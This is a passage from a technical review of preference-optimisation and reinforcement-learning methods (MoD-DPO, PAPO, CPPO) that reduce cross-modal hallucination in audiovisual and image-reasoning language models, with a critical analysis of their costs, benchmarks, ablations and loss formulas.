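Computing a log-ratio takes two forward passes, in which the model processes the input once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one. Updating the parameters also requires a backward pass, which traces how each parameter affected the result. DPO needs two forward passes through the trained model, two through the reference model and two backward passes. MoD-DPO adds four forward passes through the trained model, two for each swapped recording. These need no backward passes because of the stop-gradient. The language-prior penalty adds two more passes through the frozen model.

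Chen and colleagues' OmniDPO objective combines pairs of answers with pairs of recordings. It needs four passes of each kind because its noisy recordings do have a gradient. Chaubey and colleagues compare the methods up to convergence. The relative computation per step in the table is their total for each method divided by its number of steps, with DPO set to one.

| Method | Forward, trained model | Forward, reference model | Backward | Relative cost per step | Steps to convergence | Total, 10¹⁸ operations |
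|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 13.75 |
| OmniDPO | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 3,000 | 16.53 |
| MoD-DPO | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1,800 | 7.43 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 1,500 | 7.23 |

The relative compute totals match a count of one unit for every forward pass and two for every backward pass, so they look like estimates from the pass counts. They probably overstate the compute needed for the language-prior penalty, because a question without its recording is a much shorter input.

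The reported training times put MoD-DPO's overhead per step nearer 30% than 50%. DPO took 4.3 hours and MoD-DPO 2.0, or about 3.1 and 4.0 seconds per step. An OmniDPO step took about 3.6 seconds, less than a MoD-DPO step, although by the operation count it should have taken a third longer.

The saving in total computation is less certain than the overhead per step, because it depends on how many steps each method needs to converge. Chaubey and colleagues illustrate convergence with training loss curves scaled to a common range, but each method minimises a different loss, so a model whose loss plateaus earlier may not have learned as much by that point as another model has by its own plateau.

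A developer could reduce the overhead by storing the log-probabilities from the reference model and the frozen text-only model. Neither model changes, so these need computing only once. The outputs on swapped recordings depend on the current model, so they must be recomputed at every step. By the same counting rule, storage would cut DPO from eight units per step to six, and both versions of MoD-DPO to ten.

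## What the two terms changed in audiovisual models

Because of the stop-gradient, MoD-DPO's two terms only change how much each preference pair counts. Experiments are needed to show whether this reweighting makes a model use the right recording. Chaubey and colleagues used MoD-DPO to tune Qwen 2.5 Omni (7 billion parameters) and MiniCPM-o 2.6 (8 billion), two open models that accept text, audio and video. They also tuned both models with plain DPO and with OmniDPO on the same preference pairs.

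### Making the preference pairs

The dataset has 18,112 pairs from 10,854 videos, and other models generated all of it. Audio Flamingo 3 described each soundtrack from the audio alone, GPT-4o described the frames from the images alone, and a tagging model listed the visible objects. GPT-4o then sorted the objects into three groups: visible and audible, visible but silent, and audible but out of view. Slightly more than half of the pairs test whether an object is visible or making a sound, and the rest call for a description of only one recording.

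The full method averaged 80.4% on AVHBench when the rejected answers came from the other recording, but 77.9% when they were irrelevant.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the soundtrack descriptions. A visible object counts as silent if it isn't mentioned in the description, which is two or three sentences long. GPT-4o checked the answers against the same description, so it couldn't catch sounds that Audio Flamingo had missed, such as a faint bark.

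Most of the training clips combine the picture from one file with the soundtrack from another, which makes the shortcut less useful. The AVHBench average was 76.7% after training on matched clips alone, 78.2% after training on mismatched clips alone, and 80.4% after training on a mixture. The choice of clips therefore changed the average by up to 3.7 points, with the same loss.

### What the benchmarks ask

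AVHBench has three yes/no tasks. The first is to judge whether an audible object is visible, and the second is to judge whether a visible object is making a sound. In both, a model that answered from the wrong recording (the soundtrack in the first task, the picture in the second) would answer "yes" every time and score 50%. The third task is to judge whether the picture and soundtrack match, which requires both recordings. Kim and colleagues made the mismatched clips for this task by giving one video the soundtrack of another.

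CMM, a benchmark by Leng and colleagues, has about 2,400 questions. Three of its six subsets test whether a model relies too heavily on vision, sound or language. The other three test associations between kinds of input that a model may have learned in training, such as between dogs and barking.

AVHBench is close to MoD-DPO's training data. Both draw on the video collections VALOR and AudioCaps, though from different splits, and their questions about objects that are visible or making sound have almost the same wording. A model could score higher on AVHBench just by getting used to such questions. Such familiarity can't explain differences between methods trained on the same pairs, but it makes CMM the better test of whether the improvement carries over to other questions.

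### Where the accuracy came from

The table gives accuracy for Qwen 2.5 Omni. MoD-DPO++ is the version with the language-prior penalty, and the last two columns are unweighted means.

| Training | Visible? | Making a sound? | Matching? | AVHBench mean | CMM mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 84.2% | 77.4% | 54.7% | 72.1% | 85.5% |
| DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 59.3% | 74.5% | 84.9% |
| OmniDPO | 85.3% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 75.9% | 85.7% |
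| MoD-DPO | 87.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% | 79.7% | 87.5% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 88.2% | 83.4% | 69.7% | 80.4% | 88.2% |

MoD-DPO++ has the best score in every column, but 60% of its gain over the untuned model on AVHBench comes from the matching task. On the two tasks that test for hallucination, it is less than four points ahead of plain DPO and less than three ahead of OmniDPO.

Extra computation doesn't explain MoD-DPO++'s lead. The two baselines trained for four passes through the data and MoD-DPO++ for one, so by the operation counts given earlier, plain DPO used 2.3 times as much computation as MoD-DPO++ and OmniDPO used 4.6 times as much. But the four passes may have harmed the baselines, since plain DPO finished slightly below the untuned model on CMM.

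Splitting the scores by correct answer shows how each method improved. Chaubey and colleagues label these scores "precision" and "recall", but their supplement defines them as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

| Question | Correct answer | Untuned | OmniDPO | MoD-DPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible? | Yes | 76.8% | 75.6% | 86.4% |
| Visible? | No | 91.6% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
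| Making a sound? | Yes | 94.9% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Making a sound? | No | 59.8% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Matching? | Yes | 9.8% | 23.9% | 43.3% |
| Matching? | No | 99.6% | 99.1% | 96.0% |

With Qwen, MoD-DPO++ did worse than OmniDPO on all three AVHBench tasks when the correct answer was "no", so OmniDPO was better at stopping the model from reporting things that weren't there. MoD-DPO++ still had the higher average because it was much better at confirming things that were there. It did better than OmniDPO on "no" questions in CMM (87.2% against 84.7%) and in all three AVHBench tasks with MiniCPM.

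The untuned Qwen model labeled almost every clip mismatched. Training may have made it better at comparing sound and picture, or just more likely to answer "yes" whether or not they match. Suppose training had only raised the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount for every clip, until the model answered "yes" for 43.3% of the matching ones. If the evidence follows a logistic distribution across clips, the model would also have answered "yes" for about 3% of the mismatched ones, for an accuracy of 70%. With a normal distribution, the figures are 7% and 68%. The actual accuracy was 69.7%, so a uniform shift toward "yes" could account for nearly all of the gain on this task.

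The gains on the other two tasks are more convincing because accuracy rose by 10 to 13 points for one answer and fell by less than two for the other. A general shift towards "yes" or "no" would not produce this pattern.

MiniCPM provides better evidence on matching because it had no strong preference for either answer. With MoD-DPO++, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.9% on matching clips and from 51.8% to 59.5% on mismatched ones. Its AVHBench mean rose from 70.7% to 75.8%, compared with 72.4% for OmniDPO and about 71.1% for plain DPO. The plain DPO mean is corrected for an apparent misprint. The paper gives plain DPO 78.86% on questions about sound, but its scores for "yes" and "no" average 75.86%.

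### Which term did the work

Chaubey and colleagues also trained Qwen with some of the terms switched off.

| Terms in the loss | AVHBench mean | Difference from plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 72.07% | −2.39 |
| Language-prior penalty only | 73.88% | −0.58 |
| Invariance only | 76.04% | +1.58 |
| Sensitivity only | 77.02% | +2.56 |
| Invariance and sensitivity | 79.74% | +5.28 |
| All three | 80.42% | +5.96 |

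The first row's figures are identical to the untuned model's on both benchmarks. They should be those of a model trained with DPO, because the loss is plain DPO when all three weights are zero. Plain DPO's three-task mean, 74.46%, is a fairer baseline.

How the two terms seem to interact depends on the baseline. Relative to the untuned model, sensitivity alone adds 4.95 points and invariance alone adds 3.97, but together they add only 7.67, so their effects seem to overlap. Relative to plain DPO, the separate gains add up to 4.14 and the joint gain is 5.28, so the terms seem to reinforce each other. Plain DPO had four passes through the data, so it isn't an exact baseline either. Using a DPO model trained for a single pass as the baseline would settle the question.

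The ablation reports only averages across tasks. Because matching accounted for so much of the total gain, we can't tell from these averages which term reduced false reports of sounds, or whether either term helped on one task but hurt performance on another.

Such a trade-off did occur in a related experiment. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) trained Video-LLaMA2, another open audiovisual model, to assign a caption a higher probability with its own soundtrack than with another clip's. Training on these pairs alone made the model less accurate on AVHBench's questions about visible objects, which Baid and colleagues interpret as overcorrection towards audio. They avoided the problem by adding pairs in which the chosen answer describes the sound and the rejected one describes the picture. MoD-DPO's sensitivity term is less likely to cause this problem because it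 rewards using the video on some questions and the audio on others.

The evidence for the language-prior penalty is weaker. Used alone, the penalty did slightly worse than plain DPO, and adding it to the other two terms gained 0.7 points. Chaubey and colleagues say it helped most on CMM's questions about over-reliance on language. That is true for MiniCPM, which gained 1.4 points on those questions. Qwen gained about 0.9 points on them, but 1.5 on questions about associations between sound and language.

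### A direct check on the mechanism

Chaubey and colleagues checked which recording the answers came from. On AVHBench's questions about visible objects, they corrupted one recording at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

| Corrupted recording | Untuned Qwen | After MoD-DPO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Video (relevant) | −1.50 | −2.48 |
| Audio (irrelevant) | −1.09 | −0.25 |

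When the question was about the picture, corrupting the audio had 73% as much effect as corrupting the video before training, and 10% as much after. A fall of 1.09 nats cuts a probability to about a third of its value, while a fall of 0.25 nats leaves 78% of it. Both changes are in the intended direction, and they are the best evidence that the trained model answers from the right recording.

The check is weaker evidence that the two terms were responsible, because there are no corresponding figures for plain DPO. Mismatched soundtracks, and rejected answers drawn from the wrong recording, could have produced part of the change without any counterfactual KL term. It also leaves out questions about sound, where Qwen was weaker.

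### Tuning and chance

Both weights have a narrow useful range. Performance fell markedly when Chaubey and colleagues raised $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ above 0.02, the value they chose. They attribute this to the fact that one recording sometimes helps the model interpret the other. Accuracy on "yes" questions improved as $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ rose to 0.1, where the drop on "no" questions described earlier begins. Too heavy a language-prior penalty reduced accuracy on "yes" questions, presumably because the model also lost useful expectations.

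The paper reports this tuning on AVHBench and CMM and names no separate validation set. The weights therefore appear to have been chosen on the same benchmarks used for the main results, which would make those results somewhat too favourable. The paper also gives no repeated runs or error bars. If the questions were independent, sampling error alone would give an AVHBench mean a margin of about ±1.1 points. The six-point lead over plain DPO is well outside that margin, but the 0.7-point gain from the language-prior penalty is within it. Variation between training runs would add an unknown amount of uncertainty.

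Qwen's accuracy also rose on three tests of general ability. On DailyOmni, which requires combining sound and picture, it rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, although plain DPO had already reached 51.4%. This is some evidence that the invariance term did not make Qwen worse at combining the two by teaching it to use them separately. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.0% on the video benchmark MVBench and from 64.6% to 66.3% on the audio benchmark MMAU, though it stayed level on MMAU's speech questions.

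### Contrastive decoding

One can also compare original and swapped inputs while the model answers, without training it. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the original image and a corrupted copy, then lowers the probability of words that remain likely with the copy. Audio-visual contrastive decoding (AVCD) extends the idea to sound.

The method is closely related to MoD-DPO's sensitivity term. Without the invariance term, and with equal rewards for all answers, the best policy at the start of training is

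$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid a,v,x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid a,v',x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}}{\beta-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}}.$$

VCD applies the same formula to one word at a time. At MoD-DPO's reported weights, $\alpha$ is 1. So training can be seen as an attempt to build the correction into the model, to avoid running extra passes for every answer.

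In the comparison by Chaubey and colleagues, VCD raised Qwen's AVHBench mean from 72.1% to 74.7%, and AVCD raised it to 75.6%, slightly above plain DPO. MoD-DPO++ reached 80.4%. Its advantage over AVCD came entirely from "yes" questions, since AVCD scored higher on "no" questions, at 88.3% compared with 86.3%.

Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, found a much larger benefit from AVCD, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.8% to 79.2% on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks combined. Their method first prompts the model to identify which recording is needed to answer the question, then runs the model on that recording alone. If the answer differs from the original, the method shifts the model's internal state towards its state in the single-recording run. This method reached 82.3% without any training.

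Mi and colleagues also found that removing the irrelevant recording corrected between 53% and 74% of the model's errors on the CMM subsets they used, but only 32% to 46% on AVHBench. An invariance term is best suited to the errors that this removal corrects. When the model still answers incorrectly with only the relevant recording, ignoring the other recording won't be enough, and the model needs better audio or visual perception.

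### Results from other groups

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the research groups report different scores for the same untuned model. On the same two hallucination tasks, Chaubey and colleagues' scores for untuned Qwen combine to 79.6%, almost ten points above Mi and colleagues' figure. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) list starting scores for Qwen 2.5 Omni on questions about sound that range from 66.7% to 77.4% across papers. That range is wider than the six points that MoD-DPO++ gained on the task. Differences in prompts and in how researchers extract "yes" or "no" from an answer may explain the different scores. Ma and Lin copied MoD-DPO's results from its paper, and Mi and colleagues cite the method without testing it, so neither group replicated the results.

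Ma and Lin's own experiment tests whether a model can learn both invariance and sensitivity without a counterfactual KL term. They take two clips with opposite answers to the same question, such as whether a cello can be heard, and pair each image with each soundtrack to make four combinations. They then measure how much swapping each input changes the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. For untuned Qwen, swapping the soundtrack changed this difference by 1.64 nats on average and swapping the image by 1.68, so the irrelevant input mattered about as much as the relevant one.

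Ma and Lin then trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen on all four combinations. For questions about sound, the label matched the soundtrack. On held-out questions, the image's share of the total effect fell from 0.56 to 0.22. When image and soundtrack conflicted, the model's written answers matched the soundtrack 13.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 19.7). Ma and Lin had preregistered these tests, and four training runs with different random seeds gave similar reductions on development questions.

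Labelled swaps were therefore enough to teach much of both properties. In Garg and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, by contrast, labelled swaps achieved little without a penalty. One likely reason for the difference is that their swaps never changed the label, while half of Ma and Lin's do. Nobody has yet applied Ma and Lin's measure to a model trained with MoD-DPO. Doing so would show whether the KL terms add anything to well-chosen swaps.

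Ma and Lin also considered using the two tests as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model would earn the reward only if its preferred answer changed when the relevant input was swapped and stayed the same when the irrelevant one was. They tried this on 179 prompts with four written responses each, and none qualified. Once the model had written out its reasoning, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the image or the soundtrack, so swapping the recordings afterwards had little effect.

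## Divergence terms in reinforcement learning on images

Two reinforcement learning methods for models that reason about images also apply the two tests outside the reward, by adding a counterfactual KL term to the training objective. MoD-DPO uses the divergence to reweight examples, but these methods optimize it directly, which makes the term stronger and also more dangerous.

### Group relative policy optimisation

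Both methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so GRPO needs neither preference pairs nor a fitted reward model. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

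$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of five responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. It works on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the response. Each token contributes

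$$g_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_l,\,1+\epsilon_h)\,A_i\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The objective, $\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$, averages $g_{i,t}$ over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group and the questions. The clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20% to 30%, before the model writes new responses. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

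Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it reports something in the picture or adds two numbers. A model that correctly guesses the length of a side from the wording of a geometry question gets the same reward as one that reads it off the diagram.

### Maximising the effect of the image

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model that reads images, and sorted 200 of its errors by hand. They attributed 67% to misreading the image, such as matching a label to the wrong side of a figure. The rest came from faulty logic or arithmetic, or from a final answer that contradicted the model's reasoning.

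Their method, PAPO, adds a sensitivity term for the image. Once the model has written a response $o$ to a question $q$ with the full image $I$, it processes the same response again with a copy $I_{\mathrm{mask}}$, in which black patches cover about 60% of the picture. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big) - \eta_1 \mathcal{H}[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2\mathcal{H}[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}].$$

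The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the sensitivity term. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the last two terms penalise high entropy in the outputs on the full and the masked image. Wang and colleagues use these penalties only in the less stable settings. PAPO has no invariance term and needs no labels beyond the final answers. The extra processing made each training step 19% longer for the 3-billion-parameter model and 42% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

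The table gives mean accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge. The mean includes a second score from one benchmark, for its most visual questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model and skips questions on which the responses are all correct or all wrong. The relative gain is an average over the benchmarks.

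| Model and baseline | Baseline | With PAPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.92% | 49.92% | 4.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.78% | 61.66% | 4.39% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.84% | 49.30% | 5.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.40% | 55.24% | 5.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.01% | 63.16% | 17.54% |

The 17.5% in the bottom row is weak evidence about perception, because the DAPO baseline broke down late in training. When Wang and colleagues stabilised the baseline with an entropy penalty of its own, it reached 62.27%, less than a point below PAPO. The 7B result with GRPO also depends on the baseline. Without the reference penalty, plain GRPO rose to 61.30%, and PAPO scored 61.47%. For the 3B model, the same change widened PAPO's lead to about three points (53.15% against 50.18%), so the term seems to help the smaller model.

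About 60% of PAPO's total improvement over GRPO with the 7B model came from one benchmark, where the model counts objects in artificial scenes. PAPO raised the score on that benchmark from 73.9% to 89.8%, while the other scores rose by 1.3 points on average. Counting depends entirely on the picture, so a term that rewards use of the picture ought to help there. But the overall mean makes the improvement look broader than it was.

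Wang and colleagues repeated their error analysis and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. They also looked at PAPO's answers to 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. PAPO answered 41% correctly, misread the image on 24% and got 25% wrong for other reasons. The remaining 10% are unaccounted for. A second attempt by the GRPO model would also have corrected some of these answers, since the sample contained only its failures, but the paper doesn't report how many.

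A model trained to respond to pictures might also respond to irrelevant ones. To check this, Wang and colleagues attached images of random noise to questions that need no picture. The 3B model scored 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, and both 7B models scored just under 51%. These results are reassuring, but random noise contains nothing that could mislead a model, whereas recognizable content, such as a silent dog, can mislead it.

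### How a maximised divergence ruins a model

PAPO's sensitivity term has no upper limit, because KL divergence has none, while the reward for a correct answer can't exceed 1. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.1 with the masked one. The divergence is 1.76 nats. Cutting the masked-image probability to 0.01 raises the divergence to 3.82, cutting it to 0.001 raises it to 5.89, and each further tenfold cut adds about 2.07. These cuts don't change what the model writes when given the full image.

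Most tokens in a worked solution shouldn't depend on the picture. After "the angles of a triangle sum to", a sensible model writes "180" with either image, so the divergence is close to zero. The divergence can increase only if the model stops writing "180" with one of the images. PAPO applies its term to every token, so it rewards the model for making that change.

Wang and colleagues observed this failure, which they call hacking. When they trained the 3B model with GRPO and no entropy penalty, accuracy rose as the weight increased to 0.02, then collapsed at 0.04.

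| Weight $\gamma$ | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 47.92% |
| 0.005 | 48.55% |
| 0.01 | 49.26% |
| 0.02 | 49.92% |
| 0.04 | 34.38% |

Even with the entropy penalties, the run with a weight of 0.04 collapsed. Without them, the 7B model collapsed at 0.02, so a weight that works for a small model may not work for a larger one. Masking the whole image also made the collapse happen sooner.

The collapsed 7B model mixed unrelated words and numbers into its solutions. GPT-4.1-mini, which Wang and colleagues used as a judge, rated its responses about 18% less related to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which would be expected if the model had learned to produce a few strange tokens with enormous divergence values.

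One warning sign during training was a steady rise in the share of tokens whose probability had passed the upper clipping limit. This fits the objective, because the clip applies only to the reward part and doesn't restrain the KL term. Entropy also rose on both the full and the masked image, and the training reward fell. Wang and colleagues also describe a drastic decrease in the perception term, which is odd for a quantity that training maximises. They probably plotted it as a loss, with a minus sign, in which case the divergence rose sharply.

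They tried four remedies on the 7B model with $\gamma = 0.02$. For comparison, GRPO scored 58.78%.

| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for leaving the reference model | Prevented | 60.42% |
| Entropy penalty, full image | Prevented | 61.12% |
| Entropy penalty, masked image | Delayed | – |
| Entropy penalty, both images | Prevented | 61.66% |

If the entropy penalty applies only to the masked image, a model can satisfy both the penalty and the sensitivity term by being certain of a wrong token when the image is masked, which gives low entropy and a large divergence. Penalising entropy on the full image works better because it acts on the distribution the model generates from and discourages the model from spreading probability over odd tokens.

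The objective is still unbounded with both penalties. If the model is certain of one token with the full image and of a different one with the masked image, both entropies are zero and the divergence is infinite. The penalties block only the kind of collapse these models showed, which may be why they failed at higher weights. They also need a suitable coefficient. At 0.01 instead of 0.05, the 7B model still collapsed late in training. Its mean accuracy was still above GRPO's, at 59.35%, because it scored 92.5% on counting. On everything else it averaged 1.7 points below GRPO.

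The condition on $\tau$ in MoD-DPO has a counterpart in PAPO. If we hold the output on the masked image fixed and leave out the entropy penalties, $\beta-\gamma$ takes the place of $\tau$, and the objective has a well-behaved maximum only when $\beta-\gamma$ is positive. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.02 for both Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO, so the difference was −0.01. The 3B model trained well anyway, perhaps because training ended after two passes through the data, before the model got far towards the extreme. The calculation shows that the objective has no sensible optimum, but it does not explain why the collapse took the form it did. It predicts that the model would put all its probability on a single response, whereas the measured entropy rose.

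### The printed estimator

No one can sum over every response a model might write, so training estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. Wang and colleagues take their formula, $r - \log r - 1$, from a 2020 note by John Schulman. Write $P$ for the output distribution with the full image, from which the samples come, and $Q$ for the one with the masked image. If $r = Q/P$, the average of $r$ over samples from $P$ is 1, and the formula gives the right result:

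$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q}{P} - \log\frac{Q}{P} - 1\right] = 1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) - 1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The paper defines $r$ the other way up, as $P/Q$. The average is then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{P}{Q} - \log\frac{P}{Q} - 1\right] = \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)} - 1 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, a different measure of the distance between two distributions. When $P$ and $Q$ are close, $\chi^2$ is about twice the KL divergence, and the two versions nearly agree. They separate quickly after that. In the two-token example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.76 and the printed formula gives 5.35. When 0.1 falls to 0.01, the KL divergence is 3.82 and the printed formula gives 76.

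The two versions would also affect training very differently. If training differentiates the formula with the sampled tokens held fixed, the correct version pushes the log-probability ratio $\log(P/Q)$ upwards with a strength of $1 - Q/P$, which never exceeds 1. The inverted version pushes with a strength of $P/Q - 1$, which is 89 for the more probable token in the last example. A model trained that way would be far more likely to collapse, and PAPO's narrow range of safe weights would then tell us little about KL terms in general.

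The inverted ratio may be a misprint. The notation is loose in at least one other place, since the same passage defines entropy as $\log\pi$, without the minus sign, although the penalty is meant to keep entropy low. The paper's code would show which version produced the results. Until someone checks it, PAPO's collapse is better evidence against maximising an unbounded quantity than against KL divergence specifically.

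### A loss that fades once the gap is large

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, object that PAPO's unbounded divergence term makes the method sensitive to its settings, and that PAPO applies the term to every response, right or wrong. If the model has misread a chart, maximising the divergence reinforces the misreading.

CPPO applies both tests to the image. One copy, $I^+$, has a mild change such as a small rotation, a colour shift or a slight blur, which should leave the output unchanged. The other, $I^-$, loses most of its content through masking or a crop that keeps only 30% of the picture, which should change the output. CPPO's invariance test therefore varies unimportant properties of the relevant input, whereas MoD-DPO replaces a separate, irrelevant input.

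For each token, let $K_{\mathrm{keep}}$ be the KL divergence between the outputs on the original and on $I^+$, and let $K_{\mathrm{remove}}$ be the divergence between those on the original and on $I^-$. CPPO puts them into a contrastive loss with a temperature $T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(-K_{\mathrm{keep}}/T)}{\exp(-K_{\mathrm{keep}}/T) + \exp(-K_{\mathrm{remove}}/T)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator simplifies this to

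$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + \exp\frac{K_{\mathrm{keep}} - K_{\mathrm{remove}}}{T}\right) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{K_{\mathrm{remove}} - K_{\mathrm{keep}}}{T}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with a different margin. In DPO the margin compares two answers, and here it compares the effects of two changes to the image. As in DPO, the gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the margin grows. Rezaei and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which makes the weight shrink quickly.

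| $K_{\mathrm{remove}} - K_{\mathrm{keep}}$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 nats | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 nat | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

If the gap starts at zero, the model can gain at most 0.693 per token, however far apart it drives the two outputs. PAPO's term, by contrast, gives the same reward for each additional nat.

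However, the loss depends only on the gap. If a model's output moves by 3 nats under masking and 2 nats under a slight rotation, the gap is 1 and the loss is almost zero, although the model is far from invariant to rotation. A separate invariance term would still penalise those 2 nats. CPPO trains the model to respond more to large losses of information than to small disturbances, which is a weaker requirement than passing both tests.

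### Which tokens and which responses

CPPO applies its loss only to tokens that seem to depend on the picture. It finds them by the rise in entropy when the picture loses its content:

$$\Delta H_t = H(o_t \mid q, I^-, o_{<t}) - H(o_t \mid q, I, o_{<t})$$

Here $o_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written. Suppose the model is reading a side length of 10 from a diagram. With the full image, it gives "10" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among nine other numbers. With the masked image, all ten numbers are equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.54 to 2.30 nats. The entropy hardly changes for a word in a theorem that the model has memorized. CPPO keeps the half of the tokens with the largest entropy increases.

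This rule misses cases where masking the image reverses the model's answer but leaves its confidence unchanged. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 with the full image and "yes" a probability of 0.95 with the masked one, the divergence is 2.65 nats, but the entropy is the same both times, so $\Delta H_t$ is zero. This reversal happens when a strong language prior takes over in the absence of evidence, and it is the error that is most important for a sensitivity term to catch. Ranking tokens by $K_{\mathrm{remove}}$ itself would find it.

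Rezaei and colleagues offer a proof that the entropy increase identifies tokens that depend on the image. The proof assumes that such tokens share more information with the original image than with the damaged one, and concludes that their entropy rises. It doesn't establish the converse, that tokens with rising entropy depend on the image. Their experiment is more useful, because it compares the tokens chosen by entropy with the visual information that GPT-5-mini picked out in responses. The overlap was much greater than for the same number of random tokens.

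The method also skips responses without a positive advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, that leaves only the correct responses in groups that contain at least one error. This keeps the loss from reinforcing most misreadings, though a model can misread a picture and still reach the right answer.

These two restrictions matter more than the contrastive loss. The table shows the results as Rezaei and colleagues added the parts one by one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,100 geometry problems and tested it on four benchmarks.

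| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7% |
| Contrastive loss on all tokens | 35.0% |
| Contrastive loss on selected tokens | 36.6% |
| Selected tokens, only in responses with a positive advantage | 38.6% |

Bounding the loss was the main way of addressing PAPO's instability, but on its own it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Restricting PAPO's KL term to the same tokens and responses would show how much of the remaining benefit requires a contrastive loss, but that experiment is missing.

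CPPO was less fragile than PAPO. Raising its weight from 0.02 to 0.04 lowered accuracy from 38.6% to 35.2%, still above GRPO, whereas doubling PAPO's weight over the same range ruined the 3B model. The two weights multiply different quantities, though, so equal values don't mean equal strength. CPPO's accuracy also depended on the share of candidate tokens used. Using all of them gave 36.2%, while using only the top 5% gave 31.6%, three points worse than having no perception loss. Rezaei and colleagues don't explain this drop. If the selection were only finding the tokens that depend most on the image, a small set should have helped a little or had no effect.

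### CPPO against PAPO

In the main comparison, Rezaei and colleagues trained both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 38,800 questions as PAPO and tested them on seven benchmarks.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| PAPO | 38.1% | 46.8% |
| CPPO | 40.0% | 48.2% |

PAPO beat GRPO by two to three points in its own paper, but that lead almost disappears here. The most likely reason is that the seven benchmarks don't include the counting task. The testing software also differed, and Rezaei and colleagues don't say whether they used PAPO's GRPO version or its stronger DAPO version. They describe the training conditions as identical, but the papers report batch sizes of 384 and 512.

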